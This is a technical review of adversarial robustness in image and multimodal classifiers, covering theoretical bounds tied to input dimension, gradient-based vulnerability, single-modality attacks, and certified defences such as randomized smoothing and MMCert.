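They proved that enlarging the images doesn't change the best possible robustness if the allowed change is scaled to match. If every classifier of the original digits fails with probability at least p under changes of length ε, then every classifier of the enlarged digits fails with probability at least p under changes of length bε, and the converse also holds. The relative change is the same because the enlarged images, as vectors, are also b times as long.

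The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other. It applies a small-picture classifier to enlarged digits by first averaging each block back into a single pixel. Averaging reduces a change of length bε to one of length at most ε, so the enlarged digits are no easier to attack than the originals. Conversely, it applies a large-picture classifier to small pictures by enlarging them first.

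The same averaging works for a second sensor that exactly duplicates the first. If an attacker can perturb the two copies by a combined ℓ2 norm of at most ε, averaging them leaves a perturbation of at most ε/√2, so the system is harder to fool even though its input dimension has doubled.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared two tasks of nearly equal dimension: digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, with 3,136 values, and CIFAR-10 pictures, with 3,072. Attacks succeeded with much smaller changes on CIFAR-10, both with and without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to the greater variety within each CIFAR-10 class, which spreads the class out and lowers U. The experiment tested only particular trained networks, so it doesn't establish the theoretical limit for either task, but it shows that robustness can differ substantially between tasks of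 almost the same dimension.

### Which data allow a robust classifier?

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that most of its examples occupy an exponentially small part of the input space. Specifically, if a classifier fails on at most a share δ of inputs under ℓ2 changes of up to ε, then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its examples in a region with a volume of at most C·exp(−nε), where n is the input dimension and C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class.

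The proof relies on the fact that a safe example must lie at least ε inside the region that carries its label. In high dimensions, very little of any region is that far from its edge. Shrinking the radius of an n-dimensional ball from 1 to 1 − ε leaves (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume, and no region inside the original ball keeps a larger share of its own volume when everything within ε of its edge is removed.

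Localisation is necessary for robustness but does not guarantee it. If cats and dogs occupied the same tiny region, no classifier could tell them apart even without an attacker. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has at least 1 − δ of its examples in its own region, and at most a share γ of them within 2ε of any other class's region. Then some classifier fails on at most δ + γ of inputs under attack. Roughly, it gives every input within ε of a class's region that class's label.

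They built an example on the same sphere that Shafahi and colleagues used. The first class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point and is so dense at that point that V is infinite, which makes the sphere bound vacuous. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A classifier that draws its boundary 0.1 from the chosen point is robust in high dimensions, because nearly all of the second class is far away. In the first class, distances from the chosen point are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can push only a tenth of its members across the boundary.

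This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume a spread-out class, but it doesn't provide a general method for finding the robust classifier. Pal and colleagues cite the fact that human vision copes well with small ℓ2 changes as a reason to think that natural images are localised.

Shafahi and colleagues discuss another possible way to avoid adversarial examples, which is to let the classifier output "don't know". It could then reserve its labels for small, well-separated regions. An attacker could still push ordinary pictures into the unlabelled space between those regions, but the classifier would then refuse to label them instead of labelling them wrongly. Combining three sensors led to the same trade-off between wrong and blocked actions.

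### Measuring real images

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether errors on MNIST must lie close to the other digits, as errors must on their spheres dataset. They constructed a region containing about 1% of the digits, treated it as the full set of a classifier's errors, and found that the other digits were an average distance of 6.59 from it. For an ordinary trained network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3, so its errors were much closer than they had to be.

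Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this idea into a general method. They searched for a region that contains a given share of the images but grows as little as possible when enlarged by the attacker's budget. To find it, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. As the data and the number of boxes grow, the result converges to the true limit set by concentration.

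For CIFAR-10, one region held 14.22% of test images and grew to 29.21% when expanded by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A leading adversarially trained network at the time had an error rate of 12.70%, rising to 52.96% under attack. The gap was much smaller on MNIST, where the expanded region held 8.28% of images and the network's error rate under attack was 10.70%. Concentration could therefore account for most of the network's failures on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

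Later progress supports that reading, since the leading CIFAR-10 model listed in *Auto-ART* fails on 33.9% of images under attack at the same budget. The 29.21% is only an estimate of what the geometry permits. A better search might find a region that grows less, and no one has shown that a network could learn to make its errors in exactly that region.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation directly, using three sets of images at several resolutions. For each class they drew a box around all its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and calculated

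λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

A box with index λ has the same volume as a cube with sides of e^(−λ). For VegSeed, a collection of photographs of vegetable seeds, the average index rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the equivalent cube's sides shrank from about 0.45 to about 0.05 of the full range, while the space gained more than 24,000 dimensions. The average index also rose for photographs of food, from 0.82 to 2.27, and for AI-generated pictures, from 1.28 to 2.70.

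If a class fits inside a box, its peak density U is at least 1 divided by the box's volume. This makes the cube theorem useless for these images. At the lower VegSeed figure, the bound stays negative until the mean squared change per pixel value (on a 0 to 1 scale) reaches about 0.25, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. Real attacks typically needed mean squared changes between 0.000001 and 0.0001, which correspond to changes of about 0.1% to 1% of the brightness range.

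The exact indices may be inaccurate. A class with 300 photographs doesn't vary in most directions of a 27,648-dimensional space, so its box would have zero volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore generated at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping, filtering and otherwise altering the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of all possible seed pictures. At the highest resolution there are barely more images than dimensions, so the box's narrowest sides may be too short, and part of the rise in λ could be a sampling effect. Still, the index would have to be hundreds of times smaller before the bound applied to realistic attacks.

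In the same study, networks trained on higher-resolution versions of the pictures were easier to attack than those trained on lower-resolution ones, a trend these theorems do not explain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. Most of the theory is similarly limited. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most formal derivations use simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions.

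### Adding a second modality to the cube

None of these theorems is specifically about modalities, but the cube theorem extends to them in a few lines. The derivation below is original to this report.

Suppose an image has n₁ values and a sound clip has n₂, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Together they form a point in a cube with n₁ + n₂ dimensions, where the theorem applies as before. The only thing to work out is the new peak density. Let U₁ be the class's peak density for images alone and U₂ its peak density for sounds alone. If the modalities are independent given the class, then once it is known that the animal is a dog, the picture reveals nothing more about the bark. The densities then multiply, so the joint peak density is U₁U₂, and the bound becomes

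1 − U₁U₂·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

A density on a cube of volume 1 must average 1, so U₂ can't be below 1. With the total ℓ2 budget fixed at ε, the bound for both modalities is therefore never stronger than the bound for the image alone. Suppose U₁ and U₂ are both 100 and ε is 1.5. The theorem then guarantees that at least 99.1% of the class is misclassified or open to attack for images alone, but only 9.7% for images with sound. The 9.7% is a lower bound, so the true figure could be much higher.

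The conclusion also holds when the modalities are dependent. For any image, the joint density averaged over all sounds equals the density of that image alone. So at the image where this density peaks at U₁, some sound must have a joint density of at least U₁. Dependence can move the joint peak above or below U₁U₂, but never below U₁.

The bound can get stronger if the budget grows with the dimension. Suppose the attacker is allowed a fixed mean squared change γ per value, so that ε² = nγ for n values. If the image and the sound have the same number of values, adding the sound doubles ε² and raises ε from 1.5 to about 2.12. The guaranteed share then rises from 99.1% for the image alone to 99.95% for the two modalities together.

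Even if the budget grows, adding a modality strengthens the bound only if the class is spread out enough in that modality. The class's peak density there can be written as U₂ = exp(λ₂n₂), where λ₂ measures how localised the class is. Adding the modality multiplies the subtracted term by roughly exp(n₂(λ₂ − πγ)), so the bound gets stronger only if λ₂ is below about πγ, which is about 0.003 for a typical change of 8/255 per value. The lowest average localisation index that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured for an image class was 0.80. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for sound or lidar, but a modality as localised as those images would weaken the bound.

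The 99.95% guarantee also requires that the attacker can divide the larger budget freely between the two modalities. It does not apply to an attacker with separate budgets of 1.5 for the image and 1.5 for the sound, who can't put 2.12 into the image. An attacker who can put 2.12 into the image could do the same to an image-only model, and the theorem then guarantees 99.9995%. At any given budget for the image, adding the sound never strengthens the bound, which is consistent with the example of the ignored microphone.

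## Why do trained networks become easier to fool as inputs grow?

We can learn little about real images from theorems about every possible classifier, because each class of images occupies a very small part of the input space. Yet trained networks tend to become easier to fool as their inputs get larger. One explanation concerns the networks rather than the data, and starts from the way many tiny changes added up in the panda attack.

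### How small changes add up

The gradient of a network's error has one entry for each input value, giving how fast the error rises as that value rises. For small changes to the input, the error changes by roughly the sum of each change multiplied by its gradient entry. Suppose a network has 10,000 input values and every gradient entry is either 0.01 or −0.01. If random noise moves each value up or down by 0.01, most of the effects cancel, and the error typically changes by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the gradient can choose the direction of each change so that none of the effects cancel, which raises the error by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

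The best attack depends on which norm limits the perturbation. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker moves every value by ε, and the error rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the attacker changes each value in proportion to its gradient entry, and the error rises by ε times the gradient's length.

Both formulas treat the network as linear near the input, so they could be badly wrong for changes of a realistic size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019). They trained networks with several defences at various strengths, then attacked them with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's gradients predicted its vulnerability almost exactly, whichever defence they used. For changes this small,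 large gradients seem to account for most of the vulnerability.

### One neuron with many inputs

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that a network's typical weight gets smaller as the number of input values, d, grows. Networks start from random weights, and designers make those weights smaller for neurons with more inputs, so that the output stays about the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the panda example, had argued that the effect of an attack should grow in proportion to d, which would be true if the typical weight stayed the same size.

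A single neuron is enough to see the consequence. Suppose it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and each weight is randomly +1/√d or −1/√d. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, then so does the output, however large d is. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight changes the output by

d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input values, and changing each by 0.01 moves the output by about 0.55. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and the same change to each moves the output by about 3.9, nearly four times the output's typical size.

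This growth depends on how the attacker's budget scales with d. The neuron's weight vector has length 1 for any d, so an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget of ε can move the output by at most ε. If the attacker can instead change each input value by a fixed amount, the total ℓ2 change grows with √d, and so does the effect on the output.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth occurs in newly initialised deep networks built from standard fully connected or convolutional layers, in almost any arrangement. A wider layer creates more paths from the input to the output, but it also starts with smaller weights, and the two effects cancel. Designers can't avoid this growth by starting with much smaller weights, because in a deep network the signal would fade before it reached the output. The theorem doesn't cover residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a signal past a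 layer, and it applies only before training.

### Training on enlarged pictures

To study trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained separate networks for each size, with very similar designs and the same number of parameters. After ordinary training, the sum of the gradient entries' absolute values still grew in proportion to √d. The networks for larger pictures were easier to attack, although accuracy on clean pictures was the same at every size.

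The trained networks in this experiment became easier to fool as the input grew, but they didn't have to. As with Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged digits, a classifier can average the copies of each pixel back into one pixel, and if no copy changes by more than ε, neither does the average. The best classifier of the enlarged pictures is therefore exactly as robust as the best classifier of the originals under the same ℓ∞ budget.

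The one-neuron model shows how this can happen. Enlarging a picture from 32 to 256 pixels per side replaces each value with 64 copies. On a clean picture the copies are equal, so their random weights mostly cancel and together have about the effect of 8 weights with the same sign. An attacker can push each copy in the direction of its own weight and get the effect of all 64. The attack becomes eight times stronger relative to the clean signal, which matches the √d rule because d has grown 64-fold.

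Ordinary training doesn't correct this in the one-neuron model. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input value it multiplies, so 64 equal copies produce 64 equal adjustments. The random differences between the weights remain, because they don't affect the output on clean pictures. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a related result for a simple kind of neural network. If all the training data lie in a linear subspace (a flat slice of the input space), the trained network can keep a large gradient in directions perpendicular to it. An attacker may then be able to fool the network by moving an input in those directions by far less than the length of a typical input. The gradient is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions.

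Redundant modalities might create similar conditions. A camera and a lidar viewing the same street nearly always agree, so training includes few examples of how they could disagree, and an attacker can create a disagreement by altering the data from one of them. Real sensor data don't lie exactly in a flat slice, though, so the theorem doesn't show how large this effect is.

### How regularisation changes the trend

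Regularisation adds a constraint or penalty to training so that a network doesn't fit its training data in undesirable ways. Adversarial training is a form of regularisation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for small attack budgets, training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs has nearly the same effect as penalising large gradients.

When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on stronger attacks, vulnerability grew more slowly with picture size and eventually stopped growing. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed at first, but it began to fall at about the point where this growth had nearly disappeared. Among networks with equal accuracy, those for large pictures were no more vulnerable than those for small ones. In effect, adversarial training had made the networks insensitive to the extra copies.

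They then used photographs originally taken at a higher resolution. They collected about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, cropped or resized them to 256 by 256 pixels, and made smaller versions. Vulnerability again rose with picture size. But with adversarial training, networks that used the full-size photographs combined accuracy and robustness much better than networks that used the reduced ones. A new modality that carries useful information could likewise improve this combination, provided the developers train the system against attacks.

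The protection was weaker on new pictures than on training pictures. During training, gradients fell on the training pictures but rose on test pictures, and the gap grew with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training examples, networks may return to something like their initial gradients. They also found that stopping training early reduced vulnerability, because the last small gains in accuracy came with much larger gradients.

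Some kinds of regularisation may not help. Weight decay, a common method, penalises large weights and often leads a network to use fewer internal dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that stronger weight decay had this effect on an image model trained on CIFAR-10. With fewer dimensions, the model's features overlap more, so a change aimed at one can disturb another. The paper concludes that weight decay may therefore make some attacks easier.

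The training method also affects the shape of the boundary between a network's answers. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far 100 CIFAR-10 pictures were from this boundary in different directions. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the network's architecture or accuracy did.

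### Attacking part of the input

An attacker who can reach only one modality controls only some of a network's input values. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), motivated partly by multimodal systems, measured how much this restriction matters. They attacked image classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a standard method, but let it change each image only in a randomly chosen set of values or along a randomly chosen set of directions.

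Let dim X be the number of input values and dim V the number of dimensions that the attacker controls. Godfrey and colleagues found that the success rate depends on these numbers and the budget almost entirely through one quantity,

ε × (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p is the norm that limits the attack. For an ℓ∞ budget q is 1, and for an ℓ2 budget it is 2. Suppose an attacker controls 50 of a network's 500 input values. To succeed as often as someone who controls all 500, they need a budget 10 times as large under ℓ∞, or √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large under ℓ2. The rule is less reliable under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes.

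A linear classifier follows the same rule. Under ℓ∞, an attack's effect is ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the values the attacker controls, so controlling a random tenth of the values gives on average a tenth of the full effect. Under ℓ2, the effect is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a random tenth gives about √0.1, or 32%, of the full effect.

In the experiments, success rates dropped markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the input. That threshold depends on the attacker's budget. By Godfrey and colleagues' formula, an attacker who doubles an ℓ∞ budget needs to control only half as many values. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) mentions an attack, SimBA, that succeeded more than 98.6% of the time on ImageNet while altering as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out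 of about 150,000.

One reason partial control can be enough is that networks have many weak directions. Paiton and colleagues searched for the smallest change to each picture that produced a wrong answer, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The size of the change grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, so an attacker who can't use the best direction may have many others that are almost as good. Most mixtures of these directions also produced a wrong answer with a change of similar size.

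### Why a modality is not a random part of the input

Godfrey and colleagues tested random subsets, but a modality is not a random subset. All the audio samples in a system, for example, come from the same source, and the network may depend on them heavily or hardly at all. The researchers also varied the attacker's access to a trained network, rather than adding inputs and training a new one.

Dohmatob and colleagues show that an attacker's success depends on how well the available directions line up with the gradient. They scale the gradient to length 1 and measure the length of its projection onto the directions the attacker controls. If the projection has length 1, an attacker making small changes does as well as one with full control of the input, while at length 0 small changes have almost no effect. For k random directions out of d, the length is about √(k/d), which agrees with Godfrey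 and colleagues' rule for ℓ2.

A modality can be far from this average. Suppose audio makes up 10% of a system's input values but accounts for 81% of the gradient's squared length. With the same budget, an ℓ2 attack on the audio alone has √0.81, or 90%, of the effect of an attack on all the inputs. Attacking a random 10% of the values would give only 32%. If the network ignores the audio, attacking it has no effect. A designer therefore can't judge how dangerous a new modality is by counting its input values, but measuring the trained network's gradients gives some indication.

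### Adding a second of sound to a picture

The one-neuron model also gives an estimate of what happens when a system gains an input. Suppose an image-only neuron takes 150,528 pixel values, and a designer adds one second of speech, recorded as 16,000 samples. Assume both kinds of input have a typical size of 1 and the attacker can change each value by up to ε. An attack on the image-only neuron moves its output by ε√150,528, or about 388ε.

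The simplest design feeds both the image and the sound into one neuron, which has 166,528 inputs and weights of ±1/√166,528. An attack on all the inputs moves the output by about 408ε, 5% more than before. An attack on the image alone moves it by 150,528/√166,528 × ε, or about 369ε, which is 5% less than before because the neuron now gives each pixel a smaller weight. An attack on the sound alone moves it by about 39ε, a tenth of the original effect.

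With late fusion, one neuron handles the image and another handles the sound. A third multiplies each of their outputs by 1/√2 and adds the results, which keeps the typical size of the final output at 1. The table compares the two designs.

| Attack | Effect with one neuron for everything | Effect with separate neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Image and sound | 408ε (5% more than image-only) | 364ε (6% less) |
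| Image alone | 369ε (5% less) | 274ε (29% less) |
| Sound alone | 39ε (90% less) | 89ε (77% less) |

So even whether adding sound strengthens or weakens an attack can depend on how the inputs are fused. With separate neurons and recordings shorter than about 1.6 seconds, an attacker who controls both inputs has less effect than one who attacks the image-only neuron, even though there are more input values. With longer recordings, the joint attack has the greater effect.

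Adding sound makes the system harder to fool only if the sound adds evidence for the right answer. Both designs reduce the influence of the clean image by the same percentage as the influence of an attack on it. In the second design that reduction is 29%, so if the sound carries no useful information, the attack loses 29% of its effect but also has 29% less evidence to overcome.

These figures are also for networks with random weights. Training could make a network rely mostly on the sound, for instance if speech is easier to learn from, and an attack on the sound alone would then do much more damage than the table shows.

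### Photographs at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the broadest test of how input size affects realistic networks. They trained 192 networks on their three image collections, combining four network designs, four training regimes and four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. The regimes were ordinary training, adversarial training, and two defences that process a picture before classifying it, either by compressing it as a JPEG or by removing noise. The higher-resolution images contained real additional detail, unlike enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures.

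Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the mean squared change per pixel value that their attack needed to fool each network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, the required change fell between the lowest and highest resolutions by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures. Forcing a particular wrong answer took a larger change than causing any mistake, but this too became easier as resolution rose.

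The trend looks different if we measure the total ℓ2 change instead of the mean squared change. For a picture with n values and a mean squared change of γ, the total is √(nγ), and n is 39 times as large at the highest resolution as at the lowest. So the required ℓ2 change falls only if the mean squared change falls by more than a factor of 39. The table shows three of the networks.

| Network and task | Mean squared change, in millionths, at 64 → 400 pixels per side | Total ℓ2 change at 64 → 400 pixels per side |
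|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet with JPEG compression, vegetable seeds | 29.4 → 6.63 | 0.60 → 1.78 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, food | 316 → 56.8 | 1.97 → 5.22 |
| ResNet-50 without a defence, AI-generated pictures | 6.93 → 0.0526 | 0.29 → 0.16 |

On the food photographs, the attacker needed a smaller change per pixel at the highest resolution but a larger total change, for all 16 combinations of network design and training. Whether these networks became easier to fool therefore depends on whether the attacker is limited by the change per pixel or the total change. A per-pixel limit may be the better choice if the change must go unnoticed by people, since spreading a given total change over more pixels makes it fainter.

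On the AI-generated pictures, the total change needed to fool the network fell for seven of the 16 combinations and stayed almost the same for another. Those seven became easier to fool by either measure. The task was to identify which of ten image generators had made each picture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that input size may matter more when a classifier relies on weak cues. If higher resolution reveals faint traces that help identify a generator, a network that learns to use them will be more accurate on clean pictures, but an attacker can erase or imitate them with a faint change.

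The one-neuron model predicts the same total ℓ2 change at every resolution. The food classifiers did better than this and some of the classifiers of AI-generated pictures did worse, so input size can't be the only factor. Most of the networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, so they are quite unlike newly initialised ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes mainly from the data or from the design of the networks.

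### What networks accept as a cat

Gradients describe how a network behaves near a given picture. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead study every input that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. For a CIFAR-10 network, this manifold for "cat" contains every possible picture that the network gives more than a 90% probability of being a cat, including pictures that no person would recognise.

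To sample from this set, they started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted it until the network's confidence passed 90%. They then estimated how many dimensions the resulting pictures occupied. One of their measures, the participation ratio, counts the directions in which the points vary substantially. It equals 1 if all the variation is along one line, and the full number of dimensions if the points vary equally in every direction.

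For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real pictures of each class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring points, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real pictures. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs.

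Salvatore and colleagues found similar results for CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a written description. The pictures that CLIP matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise and varied in more than 135,000 dimensions. They got much the same result when they replaced the description with random letters.

One proposed explanation for adversarial examples is that the set of pictures a network accepts as cats extends in nearly every direction, so any picture of a dog is likely to be close to one of them. A simplified calculation illustrates the effect using a flat, filled shape with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. If the shape's centre and a separate point are both random points in a unit cube, the D − d directions outside the shape contribute (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance from the point to the shape. In a simulation with D = 3,072, the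 squared distance fell from about 500 for shapes with few dimensions to about 50 for shapes with all 3,072.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions. The most robust network still had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 for real pictures. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios for horses, dogs and deer were between 80 and 140, and some of the sampled pictures were recognisable as those animals. Every sample for the ordinary network looked like noise.

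The correlation doesn't establish that a large perceptual manifold causes vulnerability. Each sample starts as random noise and is adjusted until the network confidently classifies it as, for example, a cat. A fragile network needs only a tiny adjustment, so its finished samples are still nearly random. Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million samples per class, and a million pure-noise images would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly what they found for the ordinary network. A high ratio may therefore largely be another sign that small changes can alter the network's answer. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the ratio, so a more direct test would be to do that and see whether robust accuracy rises.

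## What can be guaranteed when several inputs are attacked?

Experiments with attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so some researchers try to prove that no attack within a given budget can change a model's answer on a particular input. The largest perturbation the proof covers is the certified radius for that input. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model gets right and whose certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's budget.

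*LiST* (2026) explains that true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean either that the model is fragile or that the proof is weak.

### Turning a vote into a radius

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier, because it uses only the classifier's answers. It has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
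2. Classify each noisy copy and return the most common answer.
3. Convert the vote shares into a radius.

If the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified ℓ2 radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as before. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this formula in 2019. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

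The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is a plane at right angles to the attack. If 1% of the noisy copies fall beyond the plane, the plane is 2.33σ from the input, which is again 1.16. An attacker who moves the input that far reaches the plane and ties the vote. For any other classifier with the same vote shares, the attacker needs at least as large a change. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the original classifier may still be easy to fool when it sees a single copy without noise.

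Nobody knows the exact vote shares, so researchers estimate them from a sample. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that its true share is at least 99.93%. That limits the radius to about 3.2σ, even for a classifier that never makes a mistake. Doubling that radius would take about 90 billion copies. Adding more noise (a larger σ) also extends the radius, but it makes the classifier less accurate.

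### How dimension affects the radius

The formula for the certified ℓ2 radius, R, doesn't include the number of input values, d. But an ℓ∞ attacker who changes every value by ε makes a total ℓ2 change of ε√d, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is R/√d. An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of about 5.4/255 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, and 0.8/255 for an image with 150,528.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, asked whether another kind of noise could do better. They considered any continuous, symmetric noise that is independent and identically distributed across the input values. When p₁ is at least one half, the largest ℓp radius that the vote shares can guarantee is at most

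σ / (2√2 × d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

For p above 2, this limit shrinks as d grows. In the example above, the ℓ∞ radius can be at most 16/255 with 3,072 input values and 2.3/255 with 150,528. Non-Gaussian noise could therefore improve on the Gaussian result by at most a factor of three.

The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of the input values. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because many of the individual noise terms cancel. For given vote shares, the boundary is therefore within a fixed multiple of σ√d of the original sum. Raising every value by ε raises the sum by dε, so an attacker can reach the boundary with ε on the order of σ/√d. The ℓp size of that change is ε × d^(1/p), which gives the rate in the formula. When p is 2, the powers of d cancel.

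This is a limit on what can be proved from vote shares, and many classifiers are more robust than that. Suppose two classes differ only in their first pixel, which is 0.25 in one class and 0.75 in the other, and a classifier separates them at 0.5. An attacker must change that pixel by 0.25, or about 64/255, however many other pixels there are. Smoothing certifies the correct ℓ2 radius of 0.25, but it certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.2/255 with 3,072 input values and 0.2/255 with 150,528. The bound is also compatible with Pal and colleagues' proof that robust classifiers exist for some localised, well-separated classes.

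Larger inputs may also tolerate more noise. If every pixel becomes a b-by-b block of copies, a classifier can average each block and tolerate noise b times as strong. The certified ℓ2 radius and √d both grow by a factor of b, so their ratio, the certified ℓ∞ radius, stays the same.

### One radius for two inputs

Smoothing an image and a sound clip together gives a single ℓ2 radius for their combined change. With a radius of 1.16, the proof covers an attacker who changes only the image, by up to 1.16, or who changes both inputs by up to 0.82 each. It doesn't cover changes of up to 1.16 to each input, because the combined change could then reach 1.64.

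Suppose the model ignores the sound. The vote shares stay at 0.99 and 0.01, but with equal budgets for the two inputs, the largest certified change to the image falls from 1.16 to 0.82. The model is as robust to image changes as before, so the whole drop comes from the proof.

Different noise levels for the two inputs can solve this problem. For a camera and a lidar, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, divide each change by the noise level of its own sensor. Applied to our example, their rule guarantees the answer if

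√(ε₁²/σ₁² + ε₂²/σ₂²) < 2.33.

Pixels and sound pressure no longer need a common unit, but the designer must still choose how much noise to add to each. If the model ignores the sound, the designer can add enough noise to it to make ε₂/σ₂ negligible, which restores the image's radius of 1.16.

A useful second input can improve the classifier enough to offset the extra exposure it creates. If the second input duplicates the first but has its own independent noise, and a classifier with a flat boundary averages the two, the noise falls by a factor of √2. This raises the winning vote share from 0.99 to about 0.9995 and the joint radius from 1.16 to 1.64. The guarantee then covers changes of up to 1.16 to each input at the same time.

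### Sampling each modality separately

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides a certificate for attacks with a separate budget for each modality. Each budget limits how many elements the attacker can change, but not by how much. An element might be a pixel, a video frame or a single audio sample. MMCert randomly selects a few elements of each modality and classifies the input using only those. It repeats this many times and takes a vote.

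Let q be the probability that a random selection contains no altered elements. If the attacker only modifies elements, the attack can affect at most 1 − q of the votes. The winner is therefore safe if its lead over the runner-up is at least 2(1 − q), apart from a tiny rounding correction. With two possible answers, this lead requires a vote share of at least 1.5 − q.

Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of people expressing emotions. From each input, MMCert kept 5 of the 108 video frames and 1,000 of the 79,380 audio samples. When the attacker could replace eight elements in each modality, MMCert certified correct answers for more than 40% of the recordings. The baseline, randomized ablation, which pools all the elements before sampling, certified none.

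The gap is this large partly because the experiments classified only 100 selections per recording. Even a unanimous vote among 100 proves only that the winner's share across all possible selections is at least about 93%. With eight changes per modality, about 61% of MMCert's selections contain no altered element, so the winner needs a share of about 89%. The baseline kept 3,000 elements in total, and only about 54% of its selections avoid every change, so its winner needs about 96%, which 100 votes can't establish for any recording. MMCert also needs about 96% at ten changes per modality, and it certified nothing at that level.

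The second task was to find the drivable road in pairs of colour and depth images from the KITTI Road collection. MMCert beat the baseline at every combination of budgets tested. When the attacker could alter more depth pixels than colour pixels, keeping fewer depth pixels made the guarantee stronger.

These budgets cover only sparse attacks. Eight audio samples are about 0.01% of a RAVDESS recording. MMCert gives no useful guarantee against attacks like the panda one, which slightly changed nearly every pixel.

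### Ways round the dimension limit

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split a picture into two smaller ones, each with some of the pixels from every neighbourhood. They smooth the two separately and average the vote shares. With two possible answers, the certified ℓ2 radius for the whole picture is

(σ/√2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(p′)),

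where p and p′ are the right answer's shares for the two smaller pictures. If both are 0.99, the radius rises from 1.16 to 1.64. If both fall to 0.95 because each picture has lost half its pixels, the radius is 1.16 again and the split gains nothing.

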